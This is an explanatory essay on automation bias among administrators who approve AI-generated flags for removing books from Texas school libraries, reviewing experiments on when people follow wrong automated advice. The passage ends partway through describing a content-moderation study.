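# Automation bias when administrators approve AI decisions about content in schools and libraries

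## How an automated flag becomes a removal

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. Researchers first studied it in aviation and healthcare, where people were already using automated aids. It has since become a concern in schools, libraries and public bodies, where staff use software to flag books, web pages, pupils' files or funded projects that may break a rule, and a person is supposed to check the flags.

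A content classifier is any automated method that sorts material into acceptable and unacceptable, from searching for keywords to asking a chatbot. A flag is an output that marks an item as a possible breach of the rules. The reviewer is whoever accepts or overrides the flag, and can be a librarian, a principal, a technology director or an elected trustee. A false flag marks an item that, on proper examination, breaks no rule.

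The process occurs on its largest scale in American school libraries. PEN America, a nonprofit that campaigns for free expression, counted 11,982 book bans in public schools in the 2025-26 school year, more than 8,100 of them in Texas, according to Texas Public Radio's *PEN America reports record school book bans* (2026). That total includes all bans, whether or not AI was involved. PEN America also says that districts increasingly use generative AI to decide which books are appropriate.

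### One novel in a Texas high school

Suppose a Texas high school library owns a novel with a sex scene in it. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 13* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 13, bars school libraries from holding "indecent" or "profane" content. Indecent content portrays sexual or excretory organs or activities in a way that is "patently offensive", and profane content includes "grossly offensive language that is considered a public nuisance". According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the Texas State Library and Archives Commission adopts the binding collection standards. Those standards must also forbid removing a book solely for its ideas or for the background of its author or characters. Whether the novel stays therefore depends on someone's judgement of how offensive it is.

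Senate Bill 13 does not require a district to use software to flag books, so local officials choose the tool and the person who runs it. In New Braunfels, near San Antonio, the district's technology director received spreadsheets of the library holdings and used AI tools to check the titles, according to Amanda Hunt, the district's lead librarian at the time, in OutSmart's *The Texas Librarian Who Refused to Stay Quiet About Book Bans* (2026).

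The decision can then take a formal or an informal route. The formal route starts with a written challenge from a parent, a district employee or a resident, on a form that asks how the book violates the standards. The district must immediately withhold the novel from students. If the district has a library advisory council, a body of at least five people, most of them parents, the council gets a copy of the challenge within five days and has 90 days to make a recommendation. The elected board of trustees then votes in an open meeting. Lubbock's school district, which follows this process, told HPPR that it had received fewer than 150 challenges in two years and had removed ten books completely and moved several others up to higher grades (*As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries*, 2026).

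Staff on the informal route receive a list of flags and act on it without anyone filing anything. Hunt says the librarians in New Braunfels reviewed the flagged books and told administrators about errors, but the software "ended up having the final say". Hunt was in open conflict with the district by then, and the district did not answer the publication's request for comment. Its spokesperson had described the flags more modestly to the trade publication K-12 Dive, saying they identified titles "that may require additional evaluation".

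Instead of removing the novel, the district can move it to a higher grade level or put it in a restricted section. If the board removes the novel after a challenge, it must also tell the teachers of that grade to take any copies out of their classroom libraries.

The last step is appeal. Senate Bill 13 lets people appeal to the board of trustees against an action the district took in response to a written challenge, and they can only challenge material that is in the catalogue. If staff pull a novel after an internal review, people cannot use this appeal, because there was no written challenge and they cannot file one once the novel has left the catalogue.

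People may not know that a book has been removed. A nonprofit obtained records from New Braunfels ISD that listed more than 600 titles as "Weeded: SB 13" (weeding is librarians' term for routine discarding). Those titles did not appear to overlap with the district's public list, according to KSAT's *Records show New Braunfels ISD pulling, restricting more books* (2026). The district replied that any title missing from the public list had been removed through normal maintenance.

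Librarians' own norms call for more people to review a flag before a book is removed. The American Library Association, the profession's main US body, holds in its *Statement of Policy* that no single staff member or administrator should remove material, and that both those who want a work removed and those who want it kept should be able to appeal. Its guidance on *Reconsideration Committees* says a committee should report majority and minority opinions to the governing body. The National Coalition Against Censorship's *Model Challenge Procedures* (2022) strongly recommend leaving the book available until a decision is made. Texas withholds the book during that period, so a challenge based only on a mistaken flag can keep it from students for three months or more before anyone rules on it.

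### What the classifier works from

The three common kinds of classifier take in quite different material, and many of them never process the text of the book at all.

Keyword matching compares a text with a list of words. BLOCKADE, a program that activists use, has a list of roughly 300 words, each with a severity score that contributes to the book's overall score, according to a report by the news site 404 Media cited in Off the Kuff's *Using AI to ban books*. A keyword search over the full text covers the whole book but ignores context, so a listed word scores the same in a health manual, a survivor's memoir and a piece of erotica. If the operator has only catalogue records, the search is limited to a title, some subject headings and perhaps a short summary.

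Title matching compares a book's title with lists and with public controversy. The best-known seller in Texas is Bookmarked, whose chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that it was working with at least 150 districts in the state. He said the software checked titles against online information, such as negative publicity on social media, and against lists of banned books from other districts, PEN America and the activist group Moms for Liberty. It did not search the contents of books. Wandler conceded that the data was partly "hearsay" and said that educators make the final decision. The company was planning a version that would flag books by their content.

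A flag of this kind records other people's objections. PEN America compiles its list to protest against removals, but a title matcher uses the same list to mark books for another look. One removal can also lead to another. If a district removes a book, the book joins a list, and a second district's software flags it because it is listed. If that district removes it too, the case against the book looks twice as strong, even though no one has read it again. Some of the lists may themselves be machine-generated. Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, has threatened districts that keep books named on a scored list from the advocacy group Recover America. The list has 2,193 titles according to the Dallas Observer's *Here are some of the books Dan Patrick wants removed from schools*. Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections*, an article on an American Library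 Association blog, puts the number at 2,266 and describes the list as primarily AI-generated.

With a chatbot, the operator asks in ordinary language whether a book breaks a rule, and the basis for the answer depends on what the operator supplies. BLOCKADE also passes the book file to a chatbot, which can then work from the text. An operator who types in only a title and an author gets an answer drawn from the model's training data or a web search. For a contested book, much of that material is about the controversy. The Authors Guild's *Industry & Advocacy News* (2026) warns that AI often draws on lists of already-banned books. In some districts, generative AI has in effect worked as a title matcher. Records that the Texas Freedom to Read Project, an advocacy group, obtained from districts show that it repeatedly recommended removing a book because other districts had banned it, not because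 it was obscene under the legal standard, as FOX 7 Austin's *Texas schools banned more than 8,000 books, report says* (2026) relates.

The wording of the prompt also affects the model's answer. BLOCKADE's prompt defines "educational inappropriateness" as "content offensive to conservative values" and tells the model to leave out any explanation, so the reviewer has no reasoning to check. Stroshane instead asked ChatGPT to summarise the educational merits of books on the Recover America list, and it defended even the titles to which Patrick objected most. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the prompt but weak evidence that the books belong in a school, since a model asked for merits will find some in almost anything.

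### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors, finds that people over-rely on AI outputs in some contexts, including medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of this automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. People may follow bad advice because they overlook signs of an error, or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A liking for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. This evidence does not justify assuming that every reviewer with a list of AI flags will defer to it.

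*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, takes an older definition of automation bias from Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This definition covers two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as when a reviewer accepts a false flag and removes a harmless book. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out, as when a reviewer assumes that the list of flags is complete and never looks at an unflagged book that breaks the rule. Debate about school libraries is mostly about commission errors, but a district that fears breaking the law has reason to worry about omission errors too. One way to avoid them is to set the classifier to flag more books, which also produces more false flags.

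Rubber-stamping means approving a flag without examining the item, whatever the reviewer's motive and even if the flag is correct. The opposite is meaningful human review, in which the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the outcome, and uses them. The librarians in Hunt's account examined the flags but lacked the authority to change the outcome.

### Three reasons for an unchecked approval

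A reviewer might approve 300 flags in an afternoon without opening any of the books. This is automation bias only if the reviewer trusts the tool, believing that it has already checked the text and applied the law. If the tool only matches titles, that belief is wrong, so it is worth asking what the vendor or the technology office told the reviewer.

Reviewers may also approve a flag because they lack the time or skill to check it. The New Braunfels review took in more than 195,000 books and resources. In Pearland, south of Houston, trustees asked ChatGPT about a purchase list of 1,400 titles that they could not personally vet, according to a Hearst Newspapers report in Off the Kuff's *Using AI to screen school library books*. *Texas senators discuss tightening school library book law* (Zeeble, 2026) reports that Shannon Trejo, a deputy state education commissioner, told senators that a complete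 review of the books already on the shelves would be a lot of work. The makers of one library program with "traffic-light risk ratings" advertise that it may cut manual review by more than 80%, according to RealClearBooks' *AI Is Supercharging the War on Libraries* (2025). A saving that large has to come from people skipping books or examining them much faster. Even with enough time, a technology director may not know how to apply "patently offensive" to a novel.

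Finally, the reviewer may have wanted the removal anyway. Some reviewers dislike the book, and others would rather lose it than fight over it. Kasey Meehan of PEN America told K-12 Dive that superintendents and principals fear for their jobs if disputes over books break out in their districts. Patrick has threatened to lower schools' state performance ratings by a full letter grade. A reviewer under such pressure can think the flag is wrong and still approve it, glad to have it as a justification.

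In practice, workload and trust act together. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is ending. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found that both the extra effort required and favourable attitudes to AI contributed to the acceptance of wrong suggestions. Participants were extracting emissions figures from company reports, a task in which hardly anyone wants a particular answer, so the study offers little evidence about prior agreement.

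Approvals look the same in a log whatever their cause, so telling the causes apart requires a comparison. The table lists what we would expect if each cause acted alone.

| Change to the review | If the cause is trust | If the cause is lack of time or skill | If the cause is prior agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer judges the book without seeing any flag | Fewer removals of harmless books | Reviewer cannot finish, or guesses | Same removals |
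| Reviewer gets the full text, training and enough time | Little change | More overrides | Little change |
| Same flag, but credited to a colleague instead of software | More overrides | Little change | Little change |
| Tool clears a book that the reviewer dislikes | Reviewer accepts the clearance | Reviewer accepts the clearance | Reviewer overrides it |

Experimenters already use the first of these comparisons. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* compared participants' errors with a faulty alert system to errors in a control condition with no alerts, and attributed the extra errors to the system's influence. A related method is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that this reduces over-reliance.

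School districts do not run experiments on their staff, so evidence in real cases has to come from paperwork: how long the reviewer spent on each book, whether anyone had a copy, whether the reviewer ever chose to remove a book the tool had cleared, and what officials wrote to each other before the screening began. In 2026, volunteers asked more than 900 Texas districts for informal reviews, weeding logs, staff emails and AI prompts, according to the Texas Freedom to Read Project's *News & Updates* page. An email sent before the first prompt that ordered staff to remove certain titles would be strong evidence against automation bias as the explanation.

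### How many flags should a reviewer reject?

The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, looks like a simple measure of diligence. To interpret it one first has to know the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged items that really break the rule. Precision depends on three quantities. The base rate, b, is the share of all items that break the rule. The detection rate, d, is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. The false-flag rate, f, is the share of acceptable items that it flags by mistake. Then:

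precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The top line is the correct flags, and the bottom line is all the flags, correct and false together.

Suppose 1% of the books in a library of 20,000 break the rule, and a classifier is right 95% of the time on both rule-breaking and acceptable books. (*H.B. No. 4448* (Hickland, 2025), a Texas bill on AI book review, includes a 95% accuracy threshold.) The classifier flags 190 of the 200 rule-breaking books, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 19,800 acceptable ones. The reviewer receives 1,180 flags with a precision of about 16%, so a perfect reviewer would override the other 84%.

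Most people don't expect such low precision from a tool that is "95% accurate". It happens because acceptable books outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on acceptable books produces far more false flags than correct ones. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of books that break the rule. If 5% of the books broke the rule, the same classifier would produce 950 correct flags and 950 false ones, for a precision of 50%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would drop to about 2%.

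Suppose the district cites the fact that its staff overrode 10% of the flags as proof of human oversight. In the 1% library, that is 118 overrides. Even if every override was correct, 872 acceptable books would still be removed. If the classifier's precision were 90%, a reviewer who made no mistakes could also override 10% of the flags.

A high override rate alone does not show that a reviewer judged the flags correctly. Someone who rejected 84% of the 1,180 flags at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate but would still remove about 159 acceptable books and keep about 159 that broke the rule.

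The number of flags is just as hard to interpret. ChatGPT flagged 57 of Pearland's 1,400 titles. A classifier with a 5% false-flag rate would, on average, flag about 70 titles on a list of that length even if none of them broke the rules. Nobody has published ChatGPT's real error rate on that list, so the 57 flags could still be correct, but their number is not evidence that they are.

A district could estimate the flags' precision by having people read a random sample of the flagged books without seeing the flags. When a chatbot labels a book as having no educational value, Stroshane asks for a similar review by a committee of trained educators and library workers who have the full text. The estimate would still depend on how reviewers interpret a vague rule. Two careful committees can disagree about what is patently offensive, so the same flag may count as correct in one town and false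 in another.

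## Experiments on when people follow wrong automated advice

Experiments on automation bias usually give people a task, an automated aid that is mostly right, and an independent way to check it. Researchers then make the aid fail on purpose and count how often people follow it. Much of the early work used simulated cockpits, where people could check the aid by reading gauges, whereas school and library administrators may have to interpret terms such as "patently offensive."

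### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map and others when any gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the map and the gauges. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers told everyone the instruments were 100% reliable and warned the aided group that the aid was not.

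Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct advice on 88 of them, gave no alert on six, and on the other six displayed an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events that had no alert (omission errors), compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid displayed a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time (commission errors).

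The aid still helped overall. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this line of research, Skitka gives average scores of 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. On the 88 events where the advice was correct, the aided students got about 11 more right than the unaided group. On the 12 where the aid failed, they got fewer than six right, by subtraction, compared with nearly 12 for the unaided group. At those rates, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would have been worse than no aid. This threshold is rough, because people would presumably stop following an aid that failed so often.

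When this aid told a student to do something, it was right 94% of the time, whereas the hypothetical book classifier in the 1% library had a precision of about 16%. The students had good reason to trust their aid, so their 65% error rate can't be assumed to apply to a school district.

The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, well below the true figure, yet they still followed the wrong ones. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But they filled in the questionnaire after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than a belief that caused it.

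Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. According to Aviation Today, virtually all of them shut the engine down because of the false message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found, in *Automation Bias*, that pilots tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely recalls checking a book may therefore be wrong, which is a reason to prefer records made at the time of the review.

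### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Skitka gave 70 students a written emergency to find out whether people who make commission errors overlook the contrary evidence or see it and defer to the machine anyway. A flight computer reports a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot has to turn off one of the engines. The students made this choice 18 times, each time with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges and a different distance to the nearest airport. When each choice for the computer was scored as +1 and each choice for the gauges as −1, the average was 0.01, which is almost exactly neutral. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Individuals did lean one way or the other, and the more closed-minded leaned slightly towards the computer.

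Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, because students who were given both readings showed no general preference for the computer. I find this only partly persuasive.

People reading a written scenario have no joystick to operate and no time limit, and the stated percentages make it easy to calculate an answer. In their later work on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave a more mixed explanation, that people both neglected the other information and believed the aid had better judgement.

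When a district reviews books flagged by software, showing the disputed passage and its surrounding chapter next to the flag can help if reviewers aren't looking at the text. It won't change much if they look at the text and then defer to the software.

### Accountable for what, and to whom?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again tested students in the flight simulator, and told some of them that they would have to justify their performance, either overall or on one part of the task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those accountable for other parts of the task, such as response speed or keeping the symbol on its target, did not. A district that holds its staff to a deadline for clearing a list is making them accountable for speed rather than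 accuracy.

The result did not fully hold for professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on airline pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The feeling may have made them more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report it.

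In a later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable.

In the master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation. Wilkins then had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in the resources they shared and in their scores, but not in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Because one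 group also thought that its play didn't count, the experiment can't separate the effect of accountability from the effect of that belief.

Research on accountability between people is older and larger. A review by Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know their audience's views. Texas administrators know the lieutenant governor's views, so accountability to an audience like that may make them better at justifying a removal without making them more likely to read the book.

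### How a good record wears down checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They used "complacency" to mean monitoring an automated system less than one should. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both arise when people move their attention away from the automated part of their work.

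The process starts when someone has too many tasks to attend to them all, and the one with a reliable aid seems safest to neglect. Because the aid is usually right, the person learns that checking was unnecessary. They then check less and catch fewer of the aid's errors, so their trust grows without the evidence to support it. When the aid does fail, they may not look at the contrary information, or may look at it without taking it in. An obvious failure can make them check more again for a while. Personality, experience and system design all affect how far the process goes.

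In an older experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants flew a simulator while an automated system monitored the engines for faults. They caught only about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low reliability. They caught nearly all of the failures when monitoring the engine system was their only task. Complacency is therefore hard to explain as a fixed attitude towards machines, because it varied so much with the amount of other work and the pattern of past failures.

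Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice does not remove them. Their account also suggests that misplaced trust is hard to correct in book screening. Although a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine will probably find out, a reviewer who removes a harmless novel may never hear about it, particularly if the title drops out of the catalogue, so the software continues to seem reliable.

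### Dutch decisions about teachers

Cockpit studies compare people who have an aid with people who don't, but Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow a prediction more readily because it comes from an algorithm. In the Netherlands, they gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

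In the first experiment, 605 participants relied no more on the algorithm's prediction than on the expert's. A second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result and also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. The researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

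These participants treated the advice as support for a conclusion that some of them were already inclined to reach. Blind trust in machines doesn't explain the results, because a person who defers to any output should defer equally whichever teacher it concerns, and should defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In book review, a reviewer might similarly accept a flag on a novel with a gay narrator and question the same flag on a classic. A log would show one acceptance and one override, which might look like a reviewer using judgement.

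The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and had used a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because it had no comparison group of civil servants from before the scandal.

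These findings do not overturn the cockpit results. If people rely too heavily on an algorithm and on a human expert to the same degree, comparing the two will show no difference. The Dutch participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, as did the students in Skitka's engine scenario, who likewise showed no overall preference for the computer. Errors are much more common when people have to find the evidence themselves while doing something else. A reviewer who has a spreadsheet of titles but not the books is in this situation.

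### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory recommender

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment on human oversight of AI. In it, 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system that its developers had programmed to be fair.

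The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less gender-biased, although the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers found that people need clearer guidance on when to override the system.

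Some of this may not be automation bias. A gauge can show that one instruction is wrong, but a single rejected loan application rarely shows that a system discriminates. The pattern appears only across many cases, so a reviewer who sees them one at a time may see no sign of it. Similarly, if a book classifier flags novels about gay teenagers more often than comparable novels about straight ones, each flag might look defensible. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare all the flagged books with those the software passed.

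### Experiments with chatbots

Older automated aids displayed a warning or a score, whereas a chatbot can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer. Recent experiments suggest that people still follow such answers often enough to do harm.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each worked through six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received correct recommendations throughout, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Neither group worked without AI advice, so part of the gap may be due to the second group missing out on correct advice rather than being misled by the errors.

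In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. Compared with people working alone, those with access to the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done improved performance, but faulty advice still lowered it. Unlike most disputes about a novel, these puzzles have one correct answer that a patient person can work out.

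Along with the emissions-data experiment by Beck and colleagues, these studies show that better technology did not eliminate the problem. They don't give a general rate at which people accept wrong chatbot advice, because the researchers chose how often the chatbot would fail and how hard the failures would be to spot. Better models make fewer errors, but according to Parasuraman and Manzey, this also gives people less reason to check for the errors that remain.

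### What reduces the errors

Skitka tested several remedies at once on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they had to. Another group was taught about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

Only the training about automation bias clearly reduced commission errors. Students who had it made an average of 2.59 out of a possible six, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told they could. Even the best group therefore followed about 43% of the wrong instructions. Neither the on-screen prompt nor a second crew member made a difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

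The result for pairs suggests that adding a second signature may not fix a review process. The second student was supposed to help monitor the system but also had a stack of multiplication problems to do, a situation reasonably similar to that of a busy colleague. The experiment did not test a committee whose members each read the book and report their disagreements.

Training seems to work better when it shows people how the system fails. In an experiment on choosing job applicants, decision makers who were told about system errors checked more thoroughly, but those who were reminded of their own responsibility did not. The physicians in Pakistan were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of general AI training. A school reviewer might learn more from ten false flags from the district's own software than from a lecture on responsible AI.

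Explanations have a disappointing record of reducing over-reliance on AI, and the reason is fairly well understood. A plausible explanation can persuade people that an answer is right without making it easier to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that explanations help when following them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when people have an incentive to scrutinise the output. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) supports this with maze experiments, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify. For a flagged book, a page number and the full passage would make the AI's claim easy to check. If the explanation only asserts that the book has "pervasive sexual themes",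 the reviewer would have to read the whole novel to check it.

Confidence scores are only a little more promising. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked people to predict incomes from personal profiles with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence helped people trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A score can help only if it reflects how likely the model is to be right and the person has information the model lacks.

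*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially in decision tasks. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, which is a reason to have someone who knows books review the flagged ones. All of these experiments predate the current models, so the averages describe older systems. The recent chatbot experiments have not shown that people have become good at spotting wrong advice.

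People who decide before they see the advice have their own judgement to compare with the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 participants choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. They also tried making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and they mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

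To judge a library book before seeing its flag, the reviewer has to read enough of it to form a view, and the district probably bought the software to avoid that reading. Tech Policy Press argues that in workplaces, time pressure, productivity targets and repeated experience of helpful outputs push people towards accepting outputs routinely.

### Override rates in public offices

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know which pieces of advice were wrong. They usually have to make do with how often officials rejected them.

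In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reports in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The government abandoned the system in 2019.

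That number shows that clerks rarely used their formal power to override the profiles, but not that they were wrong to accept them. If the profiles had been 99.4% accurate, a perfect clerk would have produced the same rate. A short questionnaire about people's job prospects seems very unlikely to be that accurate, so clerks probably accepted many profiles uncritically. But this conclusion is inferred from the tool's likely accuracy, not from a measurement of the clerks' behavior.

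The rate also doesn't show why the clerks accepted the profiles. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, pointed to lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. Only the last of these is automation bias. The rate could also understate how much judgement the clerks used, because a clerk who disliked the likely result could have changed an answer before the computer calculated the profile, and the statistics would not count that as an override.

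A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a better test. Child-welfare workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, and for a time the software displayed incorrect scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones workers should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

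These workers could consult the caller's allegations and the family's records, and they had the authority to disagree with the score. The evidence that they were catching errors came from comparing their overrides of correct scores with their overrides of wrong ones. A school district could make the same comparison for a sample of its flags if it kept the software's original output.

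## Experiments on reviewers who judge content with machine suggestions

People who judge content have no independent measurement to check the software against, and they often disagree about the right answer. The experiments closest to book review come from online content moderation and from research projects in which people sort text into categories. The participants were mostly professional moderators and people paid to take part online, not librarians or school administrators.

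### Video reviewers with pre-marked segments

Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews*, studied people at Google whose regular job was to check videos against a platform's rules. These reviewers have hundreds of narrow policies to apply and little time for each video, so they often watch only parts of it. The researchers trained a classifier on reviewers' earlier decisions and used it to mark the segments most likely to contain a violation. Reviewers could accept or reject each marked segment and add others of their own.

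The researchers set the classifier to catch as many violations as possible while keeping its precision at 40% or higher. Reviewers accepted 35% of the marked segments, and 56% of the violations they submitted did not overlap with any marked segment. Deodhar and colleagues saw little evidence of automation bias in these results. Reviewers who accepted marked segments without checking them would have accepted far more than 40%, and reviewers who watched only the marked segments would have found few violations elsewhere.

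The acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself. If 40 of 100 flags are correct, a careful reviewer might accept 35 of them, but someone who accepted 35 flags at random would, on average, approve 14 correct ones and 21 false ones. The quality of the final decisions is more convincing evidence, because accepting flags at random would not improve it. One of 150 experienced quality-assurance reviewers and two of 400 generalists judged each video, and the researchers scored the generalists against the expert. In ordinary traffic, an early version that displayed the classifier's scores as a graph raised the precision of the generalists' decisions by a relative 10% or so. Pre-marked segments raised it by about another 10%, and reviewers also caught more of the violating videos.

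The paper describes the experts as looking beyond the software's hints, which suggests that they also saw the hints. If so, a mistake that both the expert and the generalist made because of the classifier would count as a correct decision.

Conditions at Google also favoured careful review. The reviewers did this work every day, and each flag pointed them to a short stretch of video that they could check quickly. Around six in ten flags were wrong, which constantly reminded them that the classifier made mistakes. The generalists did have productivity targets, but the paper reports no political pressure to take particular videos down. The study therefore can't show how an untrained official would treat a list of book titles that a politician wants removed.

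### Labelling text after seeing a model's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that language models had a much stronger influence in their experiment, reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They paid 410 people recruited online to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main part, people chose from 20 themes about Covid and vaccination, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the answer form.

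When people worked unaided, a majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions were presented. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Participants who saw a notice that the suggestions came from AI rated them about as helpful as the other participants did.

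Showing people GPT-4's labels as text changed what a researcher would conclude from the conversations. Unaided people found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts, while people who saw the labels found it in 19.

The suggestions saved no time. People without them averaged 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks. A school reviewer who feels more confident after reading a chatbot's verdict may be no better informed.

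Some of the shift towards GPT-4's suggestions could be an improvement. Someone with 20 themes to keep in mind will overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them of one that fits. Schroeder and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong labels, so their experiment shows that people moved towards the model's suggestions but not how often those suggestions misled them.

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed and asked them to report illegal posts under the German law each one broke. The researchers based the cases on real court decisions. Participants with an AI assistant received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

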